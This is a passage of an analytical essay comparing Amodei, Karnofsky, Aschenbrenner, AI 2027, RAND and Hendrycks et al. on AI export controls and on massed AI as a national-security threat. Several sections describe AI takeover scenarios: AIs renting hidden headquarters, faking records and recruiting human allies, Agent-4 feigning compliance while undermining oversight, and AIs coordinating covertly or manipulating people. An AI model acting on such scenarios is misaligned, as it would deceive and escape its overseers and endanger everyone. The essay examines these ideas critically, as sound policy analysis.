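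Patel also said he thought the decision to trade with China in the 1970s and 1980s had been right, because it made more than a billion people much better off, even though the government stayed authoritarian. Amodei answered that powerful AI will make growth easy, but political freedom and a fair distribution will be hard to achieve, so policy should concentrate on those. He would sell authoritarian countries cures, but not chips or datacenters.

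Under this argument, export controls have less to achieve than in the January 2025 essay, where they were meant to determine which of two worlds came about, one of them with a "commanding and long-lasting" American lead. A year later Amodei said that "the other side is always catching up" and wanted bargaining power for a limited period. Delaying the other side by a year could be enough for that, if the critical moment happens to fall within that year.

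### Dates, money and motives

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus responded to the January 2025 essay almost immediately, in *AI Geopolitics debate! My conversation with China's Victor Gao*. He called 2026–2027 "made up dates" and offered Amodei a $100,000 bet that no AI would be smarter than almost all humans by the end of 2027. He also doubted that such an AI would need millions of chips. The human brain runs on about 20 watts, and he thought that with the right software, hundreds of chips or even dozens might be enough.

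The argument for chip controls depends heavily on when powerful AI arrives. Amodei told Schneider that China will probably catch up in chipmaking over 10 to 15 years, but called that timescale "almost irrelevant" because the critical period would be 2026 to 2030 at the latest. If powerful AI doesn't arrive until 2040, the controls will have encouraged China to build its own chip industry in the meantime.

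So far Amodei's dates have held up better than Marcus expected. AI's mathematical results in 2026 make it hard to defend calling them "made up", though mathematics is only one of the "almost all things" and the bet has another year to run. Epoch AI's chip counts for OpenAI and Anthropic suggest that Amodei was also roughly right about the hardware. Marcus could still be right about efficiency, because the companies may have bought more chips than the task required.

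Marcus added that the controls would help Amodei's own company, and others said the same. GenAI Assembling, in *Why is Anthropic's CEO so hostile towards DeepSeek and Chinese AI?*, pointed out that Anthropic hadn't yet released a reasoning model and read the essay as groundwork for the company's next moves. Anthropic does have a commercial interest in the controls, because its models compete with cheaper Chinese ones. But it also has an interest on the other side, because Nvidia, whose sales Amodei attacked at Davos, is a major investor in Anthropic, as Semafor noted in *Anthropic* (2026). Amodei told Patel that the case for controls was clear to almost everyone in Congress and that the arguments against it were "fishy", with "so much money riding on it". Each side can accuse the other of having a financial motive, but that doesn't show whether the controls work.

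When Anthropic wrote that smugglers had hidden chips in fake baby bumps and packed them with live lobsters, an Nvidia spokesperson told American firms to innovate rather than "tell tall tales", Fortune reported. Federal prosecutors have since charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion of servers to China, according to Anthropic's May 2026 paper. At $20,000 a chip, that is at most 125,000 chips, a lot more than DeepSeek had but still far short of millions.

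Geopolitechs' *The Global Diffusion of AI Is Now Irreversible* collected reactions from chat groups of AI engineers and investors in China. Many thought Amodei wasn't entirely wrong but had left out inconvenient facts, and one wrote that blowing out someone else's candle won't make yours any brighter. In a widely shared rebuttal, an engineer accepted much of Amodei's account of DeepSeek, including that V3 was the predictable next step on a known path. But the engineer argued that if any well-funded team could follow that path, export controls could change the pace but couldn't keep a country out, because AI is more like energy or cloud computing than like nuclear weapons.

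State media were harsher about the May 2026 paper. Science and Technology Daily's *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026) described it as the product of fear. Not all Chinese coverage was hostile. Duff (2026), in *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse*, found that an influential WeChat account had summarised Amodei's January 2026 essay faithfully and called him "gentle and elegant". A column quoted in ChinaTalk's *China Reacts to Anthropic-DoW* took his core belief to be that highly capable AI is dangerous whoever holds it. That reading fits what he said about Antarctica better than it fits the two worlds of the DeepSeek essay, where the outcome depends on who holds the AI.

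### How far behind China is, and whether the controls work

In December 2026, the best Chinese models are some months behind the best public American ones, and the gap has been roughly this size throughout the argument. Amodei put V3 at 7 to 10 months behind in January 2025. A year later Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, estimated about six months, according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026), and in May 2026 Anthropic wrote "at least several months". That summer the Chinese company Moonshot AI released a system that people said rivalled those of the best American labs, The Next Web reported. Comparisons of public models miss part of the gap, because American companies don't release some of their strongest models publicly. In April 2026, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview, a model with unusual skill at finding software flaws, only to selected partners.

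So the controls haven't produced a large lead in models. Marcus said in January 2025 that they weren't working and might have pushed Chinese companies to become more efficient. Phenomenal World (2025) judged them at least as likely to have spurred Chinese innovation as to have contained it. Lawfare adds figures from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models. Chinese open models, which anyone can download, made up under 2% of its traffic in late 2024 and about 61% of usage among its top models in 2026. The 2026 figure reflects price and openness more than model quality, and OpenRouter's customers are only part of the market.

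Amodei replied to the efficiency argument that DeepSeek hadn't been much shorter of chips than its American rivals, so a shortage can't have driven it to innovate. That is a fair point, but it means the controls weren't holding DeepSeek back much either. In the same essay he says the controls were working, since DeepSeek had a mixture of older, weaker and probably smuggled chips instead of a full set of H100s.

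There is better evidence that China is currently short of chips. Anthropic's paper cites an analysis in which Huawei, China's main AI chipmaker, produces 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. It also quotes Chinese executives who call the shortage a chief constraint, which they would be unlikely to say if they wanted the controls to look futile. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, told Axios that no other country comes close to America in datacenters or chip production.

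Anthropic attributes the small gap between American and Chinese models to chip smuggling, remote use of American chips, and distillation. As examples of remote use, it points to Alibaba and ByteDance, which reportedly train their main models on American chips in Southeast Asian datacenters. American law restricts the sale of chips but not their remote use. Distillation means training a model on the answers of a better one. Tarun Chhabra (2025), of Anthropic, told a Senate committee that Chinese labs use it to make up for their lack of computing power. In January 2025 Amodei had declined to take a position on reports of distillation. If distillation is now much of the reason the gap is small, then access to chips matters less to the quality of a country's models than his essay claimed.

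The explanation may well be right, but it makes the policy difficult to test, because a wide gap would be taken to show that the controls work and a narrow one that they leak and need tightening. Nobody can observe what Chinese companies would have built with unlimited chips, and Washington has changed the rules too often for a clean comparison over time. ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition* accuses the company of being unwilling to consider contrary evidence. Anthropic has made one testable prediction, that closing the leaks could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. If governments close them and the gap stays at half a year, that would be evidence against the explanation.

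The gap between models also doesn't measure the number of geniuses. How clever each one is depends on the model, which a company can train abroad, distil or steal, but the number that can run at once depends on chips. With equally good models and 11 times the computing power, America could run 11 times as many instances at the same speed, and a benchmark comparing the models would show no difference. Renting chips abroad helps less with running models than with training them. As Amodei told Schneider, a company that trains a model on rented chips keeps the model, but the chips' owner can cut off access in an instant, and every instance running on them would stop.

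## Other writers on massed AI as a rival power (2022 to 2025)

Amodei wasn't the first to imagine AI as a population large enough to worry a state. Holden Karnofsky estimated in 2022 how many copies of an AI could run, and by the spring of 2025 a former OpenAI employee, two RAND analysts, a former chief executive of Google and a team of forecasters had published their own accounts. They disagree about what the mass of AI would be. It may be an actor that pursues its own aims against people. It may be a weapon that does what its owner wants, in which case the owner is the danger. Or it may be a prize that states compete to build, steal or wreck, in which case a war could start before anyone has it.

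The right policy depends on whether AI is treated as a prize, a weapon or an actor. Guards and encryption protect a prize from thieves, but they don't help against an AI that is already working inside the facility. A threat of retaliation might restrain the owner of a weapon, but nobody knows how an AI would respond to one. Most of these writers switch between roles, so it helps to check which role each recommendation depends on.

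### Winning by numbers

Karnofsky published *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* on his blog, Cold Takes. He has since joined Anthropic, a move he discusses in 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*. He uses "defeat" in the post's title to mean that AI systems could kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone. He sets aside whether they would want to. He asks the reader to suppose that "for some weird reason" people keep building AI systems that work together to overthrow humanity, and to consider who would win.

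The philosopher Nick Bostrom had already described how a superintelligence might win through abilities far beyond ours, such as inventing new weapons or manipulating people. Karnofsky thinks we would be in trouble even if each AI were only as capable as a person working remotely from a computer. He takes his figures from Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report, which estimates how much computing human-level AI would need. His hypothetical system arrives around 2036 and takes 10^30 operations to train and 10^14 operations per second to run. The computing power used to train it could then run one copy for 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years, which is equivalent to running some 300 million copies for a year each. That many copies would be over 1,000 times the staff of Intel or Google, over 100 times the American armed forces including reserves, and 5 to 10% of the world's working-age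 population.

He treats this as a starting point. The copies could earn money, for example by trading in financial markets, and use it to rent more hardware. They could also research how to run more copies on the same chips. Either approach might increase their number to billions.

People could still switch off the servers, but Karnofsky explains in a long appendix why he takes little comfort from that. The AIs would need what he calls a headquarters, property where they can run servers undisturbed. They might recruit human allies to rent it for them, or fake the records on a company's machines so that they seem to be working for it. From there they could make money, develop weapons and become strong enough that people would hesitate to attack them, as they do with many small countries today. These AIs would be much closer to a real country than the ones in Amodei's datacenter, because they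 would hold territory of their own.

He thinks running only a few AIs wouldn't remove the danger, because as long as there are many computers for hire, one escaped AI could rent some and multiply. He borrows Carl Shulman's image of "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks" to describe this risk.

The hardware to run Karnofsky's 300 million AI copies doesn't exist yet. A million H100s, roughly the largest datacenter of late 2026, could run about 3 million copies at the 10^14 operations per second he assumes for each, which is less than a thousandth of the number of workers in the world. Training his model on those chips would take a century. Running all 300 million copies would take about 100 million H100s. If the computing capacity of the largest datacenter keeps doubling every seven months, one site will have that much around the end of 2030, well before the 2036 date he uses, but at the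 efficiency of current sites it would draw roughly 100 gigawatts.

The assumption of coordination is harder to defend than the arithmetic. Karnofsky often hears the objection that many companies and governments will have AI, so one group's systems can hold another's in check. He grants that this answers many horror stories about AI, but thinks it fails if the AIs share goals that differ from ours and are willing to coordinate, because then only the totals on each side matter. That is true, but he asked the reader to grant that premise at the beginning. He leaves the details of coordination to a footnote, where he suggests that the AIs could open email accounts and write to one another.

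Numbers alone usually don't bring down a government, which often rules for decades over people who vastly outnumber it. Karnofsky himself uses the comparison with revolutions to show that people can start fighting very quickly once they see a chance of acting together. But the comparison also suggests that a population can for a long time be large enough to win and never get that chance. The essay makes a good case that a hostile and united population of AIs would be dangerous to everyone, but it leaves open how likely such a population is. Karnofsky acknowledges this, saves the question of motives for later posts, and recommends only that people start worrying before that question is answered.

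### Fewer, faster and already inside

*AI 2027*, the April 2025 scenario for which Dean made his chip forecast, has a much smaller AI population. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and his co-authors follow a fictional American company called OpenBrain, which is 3 to 9 months ahead of its competitors and wants AI above all to speed up AI research. In June 2027 OpenBrain has a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", a phrase taken from Amodei, and most of its human staff can no longer contribute much. By September it runs 300,000 copies of a model named Agent-4 at about 50 times human thinking speed, so each copy does about a year of thinking every week. Together they are equivalent to 15 million workers at human speed, the same number that a million H100s supply at Davidson's pace.

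In *AI 2027*, Agent-4 is an actor in its own right, but it doesn't begin by fighting anyone. The company becomes a corporation of AIs with fewer and fewer human managers, who understand less and less of its work. Agent-4 pretends to comply with them while it undermines their oversight and prepares to shape its successor, Agent-5. It needs no headquarters of its own, because its work already determines what the next model will be like. Coordination is also more plausible here than in Karnofsky's essay, because the 300,000 workers are copies of a single model.

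The AI is also something states compete for, and Chinese spies steal an earlier model. The story has two endings. In one, the Americans keep racing and the AIs eventually wipe out humanity, while in the other the Americans slow down, return to a safer design and stay in charge. Kokotajlo and his co-authors offer both as forecasts and say neither is a recommendation.

The simplest objection to a dated scenario is that its dates may be wrong, and some of the predictions in *AI 2027* can already be checked. In the scenario, OpenBrain's cluster at the end of 2025 has 2.5 million H100-equivalents, for which it has paid $100 billion. Epoch AI puts the capacity OpenAI was actually using then at 1.74 million, about 30% less. *AI 2027 in 2026* (2026), a blog post published in June 2026 by the technology company Apolo, found that the measurable quantities lagged the scenario by about a third, while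 the qualitative predictions, such as the shift to autonomous agents and automated coding, had held up well. A company blog is weak evidence, but the two results agree. If lagging by a third means that progress runs at two thirds of the predicted pace, the 26 months from publication to the country of geniuses become 39, and it arrives in July 2028, which is still soon for a government that has to prepare.

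A deeper doubt is whether so many AI researchers would speed up research as much as the scenario needs. Leopold Aschenbrenner had addressed that objection the year before.

### From researchers to weapons

Aschenbrenner had worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI much smarter than people. He published *Situational Awareness*, a book-length series of essays, in June 2024, four months before *Machines of Loving Grace*. In the chapter *From AGI to Superintelligence*, he estimates that by about 2027 models running on the available chips could do the work of 100 million human researchers. Soon afterwards, he writes, there could be 100 million automated researchers, each working at 100 times human speed.

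He assumes that people think at about 100 tokens per minute, a sixth of Davidson's 10 per second, so by Davidson's measure the 100 million would be about 17 million. He says the exact numbers don't matter much, and his own assumptions support this. The automated researchers would have no more chips for experiments than human researchers would, and he expects a million times more research effort to make progress only about ten times faster. If the pace of progress grows as a power of effort, the exponent is 1/6, since (10^6)^(1/6) = 10. Doubling the number of researchers, for example from 50 million to 100 million in Amodei's country, would then speed up AI research by a factor of 2^(1/6), or only about 12%.

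The best counterargument Aschenbrenner had heard came from his friend James Bradbury. Tens of thousands of academics work on machine learning, yet they contribute little to progress at the leading companies. Bradbury attributed this to a lack of computing power and thought extra AI researchers would run into the same shortage. Aschenbrenner replies that far fewer of the academics are comparable, that most had until recently worked on other things, and that they don't know what the companies know. They also can't read every paper ever written or spend a decade checking each line of code.

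These are good reasons to think that academics are a poor test of the idea. They don't show that the speedup would be ten times rather than two, and Aschenbrenner offers little evidence for ten except that some human researchers get ten times as much done as others with the same chips. Kokotajlo and his co-authors allow for the same shortage and estimate a speedup of about 50 times. These estimates are too far apart to justify planning around a particular month.

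In *The Free World Must Prevail*, Aschenbrenner argues that faster AI research leads to superintelligence (AI vastly smarter than any person), which he calls the most powerful weapon anyone has ever built. He writes that billions of automated scientists would compress a century of progress in military technology into less than a decade. Amodei soon made nearly the same forecast for medicine but did not extend it to weapons.

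Aschenbrenner's main evidence that such a lead would decide a war is the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, in dug-in positions, and the American-led coalition barely matched it in numbers. But the coalition had technology 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's and won the ground war in 100 hours. It lost 292 troops and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 troops and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could give as large an advantage, perhaps enough to find a rival's submarines and missile launchers and destroy its nuclear deterrent before the rival could respond.

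The example counts against Karnofsky's method, because the side with better technology won without having more people. It is incomplete as evidence about AI, because by 1991 the coalition had spent decades building those weapons and training soldiers to use them, whereas a state with better AI would begin with only better designs. Aschenbrenner answers that robot factories would turn designs into weapons quickly, and that superhuman hacking might disable an enemy's forces without any factories. The hacking argument looks stronger now than it did in 2024, given what models like Mythos Preview can do with software flaws, though finding flaws is still far short of disabling an army.

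In *The Project*, Leopold Aschenbrenner predicts that by 2027 or 2028 the American government will be running AGI development in some form, with a few hundred core researchers in a secure location and trillions of dollars from Congress. This needn't mean outright nationalisation. The companies might agree, more or less voluntarily, to merge their efforts and work for the Pentagon much as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do. His best reasons are that startups can't keep out Chinese spies and that no "random CEO" should command something comparable to the nuclear arsenal. He says he is mainly predicting government control, although he also calls it the only sane option.

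Aschenbrenner is concerned with the security of America and its allies. He wants them to be about two years ahead so that they can stop partway for about six months if their AI looks unsafe. Amodei gave Schneider the same two figures in early 2025 as a reason for export controls. Aschenbrenner expected that unless the companies locked down their secrets, China would steal the important algorithms within 12 to 24 months and the lead would be lost. When that period ended in June 2026, the best Chinese models were still some months behind.

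Early critics questioned the premises. In August 2024 Trent Kannegieter argued in Lawfare that the claim of AGI by 2027 rested on assumptions that needed more scrutiny, though the results of 2026 make that date harder to dismiss. In *An AI Manhattan Project Is Not Inevitable*, a startup employee raised a harder question by asking which difficult step Washington could stop China from reproducing. The writer didn't think it could be the software that turns a model into a useful agent, since a few engineers at the startup had built a good version in a few months. Chips are a more plausible candidate, which leads back to the debate over export controls, but a government can control chips without running the laboratories.

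### RAND's five problems

In February 2025, Jim Mitre and Joel Predd of RAND set out five problems that artificial general intelligence might pose for national security: "wonder weapons", broad shifts in national power, non-experts who learn to make weapons of mass destruction, AI systems with their own agency, and instability while countries compete. They treated separately several dangers that Aschenbrenner combines. A year later, Amodei put five questions of his own to an imagined adviser.

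That March, Mitre (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, asked a Senate subcommittee what the government would do if a company announced a model that could do the work of a million programmers, each as good as the top 1%, "at the touch of a button". The figure is cautious compared with others in the genre. Under the assumptions behind the million-chip illustration, a million such programmers would need about 67,000 H100s. The leading companies already had that many, so they lacked only a model that good.

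The RAND list includes AI as a weapon, an actor and a prize. A state with a wonder weapon and an amateur with an engineered virus would both be using AI as a weapon, although very different agencies would have to stop them. AI is an actor in the problem of agency, and much of the instability comes from competition for AI as a prize. According to The Washington Times (2025), Mitre warned senators of "a significant first-mover advantage" if a decisive weapon suddenly emerged. Aschenbrenner would agree, but he treats such a weapon as close to certain. RAND's position, as the Berkman Klein Center summarises it, is only that AGI is plausible and that its pace and consequences are very uncertain.

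History gives some reason to rank shifts in power above wonder weapons. According to a paper on AI and international security hosted by OpenAI, broad technological advances and long-run economic strength have often changed the balance of power more than particular weapons did. If that pattern holds, a country of geniuses would matter mostly through its effect on an economy over many years, and a lead of a few months would matter less than Aschenbrenner thinks. He could answer that nuclear weapons were an exception and that AI will be another. But one exception is little evidence of how often to expect them, so Mitre and Predd seem right to list both possibilities.

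The list is less helpful to someone who has to choose. Mitre accepted part of this criticism in a June 2025 talk, where he stressed that progress on one problem could make another worse. NSI's *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025) summarises the talk. Aschenbrenner's project is a good example. Moving the researchers to a secret site would make theft harder, but a rival that could no longer see their work might well assume the worst.

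### Would a rival wait?

Aschenbrenner recognizes that a rival might strike first. He proposes that once America is clearly going to win, it should offer China non-interference and a share of the peaceful benefits in return for accepting rules against the spread of dangerous AI. The deal is partly meant to prevent a last-ditch attempt at sabotage. But in his final footnote he writes that the losing side will have "a big incentive" to disable the enemy's clusters before the leader pulls away for good. China would therefore have most reason to attack just before an American victory became certain, which is before the deal would be offered.

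In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) base their whole plan on that incentive. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was then head of the data company Scale AI. Without naming Aschenbrenner, they object to a Manhattan Project for superintelligence because rivals would not tolerate one. A state that loses control of its AI endangers every other state, and a state that keeps control can dominate them, so rivals have reason to sabotage the project either way.

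*Superintelligence Strategy* describes the smallest population by headcount, 10,000 copies of one AI researcher working at 100 times human speed, which is equivalent to a million researchers at human speed. It warns of what could happen when such a group designs its own successors without human help, a process it calls an "intelligence recursion". It also makes explicit what the image of a country only suggests, that a state's power used to rest on wealth and population but may come to depend on its number of AI chips, because chips turn capital into labour.

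The three writers count rival states, terrorists and uncontrolled AI systems as separate threats, so AI is again both a weapon and an actor. But their best-known proposal, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), treats AI as a prize that no state should be allowed to win alone. The name comes from the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age. States would threaten to sabotage any project that seemed about to give one of them control over the rest. They could start with covert cyberattacks that spoil a training run and go as far as bombing the datacenters. Hendrycks and colleagues think this situation already exists, more or less, and want to make it safer by having states agree on the steps of escalation, let each other see into datacenters and build them far from cities. They also want to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists and have more chips made at home.

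Of the five texts, this one contains the clearest securitizing move in the Copenhagen School's sense. Hendrycks and his co-authors say that AI threatens the survival of states, and they defend measures that would normally count as acts of war. Amodei's request for narrow government action is mild by comparison. Hendrycks and his co-authors cite two precedents. Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and American officials in the early 1960s seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme. Neither attack took place, so the precedents are better evidence that great powers consider prevention than that they carry it out.

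Hendrycks and Khoja replied to several critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (September 2025). Iskander Rehman of RAND and his colleagues had asked why a state would give up its AI project to avoid sabotage, since it would lose the project either way.

The strength of this objection depends on how much other damage the saboteur does. Let p be the chance that a racing state gets to superintelligence before sabotage stops it, V the value of getting there, and D any damage from the sabotage beyond the loss of the project. Racing is worth pV − (1 − p)D and giving up is worth nothing, so the threat deters only if D is greater than pV/(1 − p). If D is zero, the threat never deters a state that has any chance of success. D must exceed a ninth of V if sabotage works nine times in ten, and all of V if it works half the time.

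Hendrycks and Khoja in effect supply the missing deterrent. They say a state that races anyway would have to spend heavily on protecting its datacenters, leaving less for research, and would face further escalation and "sober next steps". This is a fair answer, but it is hard to reconcile with another of their replies. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney had objected that MAIM lacks the reliable retaliation that makes nuclear deterrence work. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM doesn't depend on retaliation, because the sabotage itself stops the project, and they compare it to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. Preventive action of this kind may well delay a rival, but deterring a determined one also requires the threat of something worse afterwards.

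Wildeford and Delaney also doubted that either side could get far enough ahead to dominate, since American and Chinese AI are only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a recursion could turn a gap of months into an enormous one. David Abecassis had raised nearly the opposite objection, that a recursion might take only days or weeks, too little time for anyone to react. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections put it at months to years. Their argument therefore works only if the recursion is fast enough to frighten a rival but slow enough for the rival to intervene. It might be, but guesses about how much automated researchers would speed up progress range from ten times to 50 times or more, so nobody can be sure.

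Jason Ross Arnold raised the problem that it is hard to see what a rival is doing. Hendrycks and Khoja accept this, but say that any race for superintelligence has the same problem and that inspections would help. Their own redline, a large fleet of AIs designing the next generation entirely by themselves, is especially hard to monitor. A satellite can photograph a datacenter and its cooling equipment, but the images can't show whether the instances inside are answering customers or designing their successors. The operator can also switch them from one job to the other without changing anything visible from above. Even with full access, two honest observers might disagree about whether someone had crossed the redline, because there is no sharp line between research with a lot of AI help and research without people.

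Hendrycks and Khoja borrow Amodei's phrase when they say a rival would be entitled to disrupt an exclusive "country of geniuses", and they add that these would be military geniuses. They also quote his January 2025 argument for a lasting American lead as evidence that the companies really are planning a recursion, which they treat as a reason for other states to prepare sabotage.

| Text | Workforce at human speed | Main role of the AI | Whose security | Response |
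|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky, 2022 | About 300 million | Actor | Humanity's | Worry before the question of motives is settled |
| Aschenbrenner, 2024 | 100 million | Weapon | America's and its allies' | State-run project, secrecy, a two-year lead |
| Mitre and Predd, 2025 | 1 million programmers | All three, kept apart | America's | Plan for five problems whose remedies may conflict |
| Hendrycks and colleagues, 2025 | 1 million | Prize | Every state's | Threats of sabotage, limits on spread, chipmaking at home |
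| *AI 2027*, 2025 | 15 million | Actor | Humanity's | None recommended; a slowdown in one ending |

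## The country as a threat to assess (January 2026)

By September 2025, Hendrycks and Khoja had used Amodei's image of a country of geniuses to warn about military projects. Amodei discussed the image's military implications himself in *The Adolescence of Technology*, published on 26 January 2026. The essay covers five kinds of danger from powerful AI and starts from the definition he had earlier written to introduce cures and economic growth.

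### The same definition, a different reader

Amodei repeats his 2024 definition of powerful AI, changing only a little punctuation. In 2024 he then asked how quickly the "country of geniuses" could solve problems, but in 2026 he discusses how soon it could arrive and then asks the reader to imagine being the national security adviser of a major state.

In the thought experiment, the country of 50 million appears somewhere in the world around 2027, and the adviser has to assess it and respond. Amodei thinks a competent official would probably report to the head of state that it is the most serious national security threat in a century, "possibly ever". Fortune (2026) noted that he didn't say which threat of a century ago he meant.

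Amodei says the country can take ten cognitive actions for each of ours, though in the same sentence he puts AI at "hundreds of times" human speed. He may have been allowing for the time the AIs spend waiting for slower processes, but he doesn't say so. An adviser would want to know which number to use, because a week-long crisis would give the country 70 days to think at ten to one and almost six years at 300 to one. At the higher speed, the 50 million geniuses would do as much thinking as 15 billion people, nearly twice the world's population.

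Amodei's caveat that the geniuses could have almost any motives is a bigger concession than it sounds, because those motives are most of what an adviser would need to find out. He sets the problem aside "for now" and asks five questions, each based on a different unstated assumption about the geniuses' motives.

### Five questions about five different countries

He begins with what he calls autonomy risks, which concern what the country wants, whether it is hostile, and whether it could dominate the world through weapons, hacking, influence or manufacturing. Here the country is a foreign power with a will of its own, and the adviser's job is much the same as with any other.

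He then supposes that the geniuses follow instructions, as mercenaries would, and asks whether terrorists could hire some. He takes the argument from an essay the computer scientist Bill Joy wrote 25 years earlier. Killing on a large scale takes both motive and ability, which rarely go together because someone with the training to make a biological weapon usually has a career and a lot to lose. A rented genius would give the ability to people who have only the motive. By mid-2025, Anthropic's measurements suggested that AI models might already be doubling or tripling the likelihood of success in several relevant areas.

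An attacker may need only one instance, so this risk grows with the number of customers and hardly depends on the size of the population. If each of a million people had a one-in-a-million chance of attempting a serious attack in a given year, the chance of at least one attempt would be about 63%. Amodei thinks the best objection is that most people who could attack won't. A biological attack might infect the attacker, is hard to aim, and takes months of patience that most disturbed people don't have. He would bet against an attack happening right after one becomes possible, but he worries because it would take only one person with a very rare motive among millions of users over some years.

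His next case is a country that a dictator or a rogue company has built and controls, and could use as a weapon. He is much more worried about this than about terrorists. Rulers today need people to carry out their orders, and there are limits to what people will do, but AI would remove that check. He lists swarms of armed drones, surveillance of all the world's communications, propaganda written for each person over years, and a "virtual Bismarck" to advise on strategy. The size of the population matters here because the danger is that one owner becomes stronger than everyone else combined. He thinks a war between a state that owned the whole AI country and a state with nothing like it would resemble a war between humans and mice.

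In the question on economics, the geniuses are peaceful and sell their work, so the country is a trading partner. Amodei had predicted in 2025 that AI could displace half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. Economists usually answer that people gain from trading even with someone who is better at everything, because each side can specialise in what it does relatively well. Amodei thinks this argument fails if AI is thousands of times more productive, since even a tiny cost of arranging the trade would outweigh the gain. If an AI works 1,000 times as fast as a person, giving someone a task that takes them an hour saves the AI only 3.6 seconds, so delegating is pointless if the task takes longer than that to explain.

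This country's earnings go to its owners, whereas an ordinary trading partner keeps its earnings and spends some of them on imports. Amodei imagines revenues of about $3 trillion a year and personal fortunes well into the trillions. A company would earn that revenue by supplying a quarter of a $60 trillion labour market at a fifth of the human price. He worries that ordinary citizens would lose their political influence once the economy no longer depended on them.

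The last question, on indirect effects, barely uses the image of a country. Amodei is thinking of a century of change arriving in a decade, with much longer lives, altered human biology, people who let an AI tell them what to do all day, and people who can't find a purpose. Nobody in these examples means any harm, so the situation is more like living through the industrial revolution than having a dangerous neighbour.

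A country can't be both hostile and perfectly obedient, so the five questions describe five different possible countries. An adviser would need some idea of how likely each one is, but Amodei gives no probabilities. His question on economics applies only if the country is *not* a security threat, and a government would normally pass such a question to its finance ministry. Four of his five questions are close to problems on Mitre and Predd's list at RAND. He asks no separate question about the fifth problem on that list, instability while states compete to build such an AI, although Hendrycks and his colleagues had based their whole plan on it.

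Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, a long reply on his blog, accepts all five as real problems but says they obscure the main one, which is that the geniuses would immediately start building better AI, so the country wouldn't stay at that size or ability for long. Amodei says earlier in the essay that AI may be one or two years from building its own successors without help. According to Axios, AI was already doing 90% of the programming for Anthropic's products. But the adviser assesses a country whose size and ability stay the same.

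### Could it take over?

Amodei thinks the country would clearly have "a fairly good shot" at taking over the world, by force or influence, if it chose to. Its inhabitants could divide the work among software, hacking, research on physical technologies, building relationships and statecraft. He writes that people feared this from Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union, so it makes sense to fear it from a much more capable country. Mowshowitz finds even this too timid and thinks such a country could obviously take over.

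The historical comparison is of limited help because Germany and the Soviet Union had farms, mines, factories and millions of soldiers, while Amodei's country has only datacenters. Even with those resources, neither took over the world. Amodei considers the lack of bodies the best argument against a takeover, and replies that the geniuses could take control of existing machines, such as self-driving cars, or design and build robots. A footnote adds that they could manipulate or pay people. The footnote's point is the strongest, because people already do a great deal of work for employers they have never met, and hiring them doesn't require a new industry.

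Having no bodies also makes the country harder to defend. It depends on people for power, cooling and replacement parts, and it can't physically guard its datacenter. Karnofsky recognised this problem in 2022 and gave his AIs a headquarters where nobody would disturb them. Amodei doesn't say how his AIs would get one. They might not need one for some time if they kept working normally for customers while they prepared, but then a lot would depend on nobody noticing the preparations.

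Amodei also leaves out the limits he described in 2024, when he argued that the speed of the outside world, missing data and complexity would slow the geniuses down, however clever they were. Those limits apply to conquest as much as to cancer research. A drone factory takes time to build, new weapons need testing, and a plan to steer a foreign government depends on predicting something at least as complicated as a cell. He also counted laws and the risk of hurting people as constraints on an *aligned* AI, but a hostile one would ignore them. The argument for a takeover is therefore fairly good if hacking and persuasion would be enough, but much weaker if the country has to make things.

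Like Karnofsky, Amodei considers the objection that many AI systems will keep one another in check, as people do. He answers that people vary enormously, while AI companies share training methods that may fail in the same way, and all systems may derive from a few base models. Shared methods can make it much more likely that every system fails at once. Suppose five companies' models each have a 10% chance of a dangerous flaw. If the flaws are independent, all five models will be flawed in one case out of 100,000. If half of each model's risk comes from a technique they all use, all five will be flawed about 5% of the time, or 5,000 times as often.

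But models that fail in the same way needn't be on the same side. The Soviet Union and China had much the same ideology and nearly went to war in 1969. Two companies' models might both learn to hide things from their developers and still have no reason to help each other. Mowshowitz says in an aside that he expects advanced AIs to reason about one another well enough to coordinate almost perfectly, in which case such models could work together anyway. He also points out that AIs differ in strength far more than people do, because one system can have orders of magnitude more hardware than another. Human balances of power depend on even the strongest person being in only one place at a time, needing the help of others and eventually dying.

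When he discusses dictators, Amodei himself wants a balance of power. He argues that only someone with a comparably smart and numerous country of geniuses can counter drones, hacking and propaganda. The two positions are compatible, since rival owners have opposed interests even if their models share a flaw. But they are in tension, because a second country of geniuses protects its owner against the first and, if its builders used the same methods, is also one more place where those methods can fail.

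### Nuclear weapons

Amodei isn't "totally sure" that a nuclear-armed state could still deter any country by threatening to retaliate. Like Aschenbrenner, he thinks powerful AI might find ways to locate and destroy nuclear submarines. It might also influence the people who operate the weapons, or attack the satellites that detect launches. A takeover by surveillance and propaganda might never reach a point at which anyone would consider firing. In a footnote, he adds that the attacker might doubt the threat and attack anyway, because it isn't clear that a government would use nuclear weapons against a swarm of drones.

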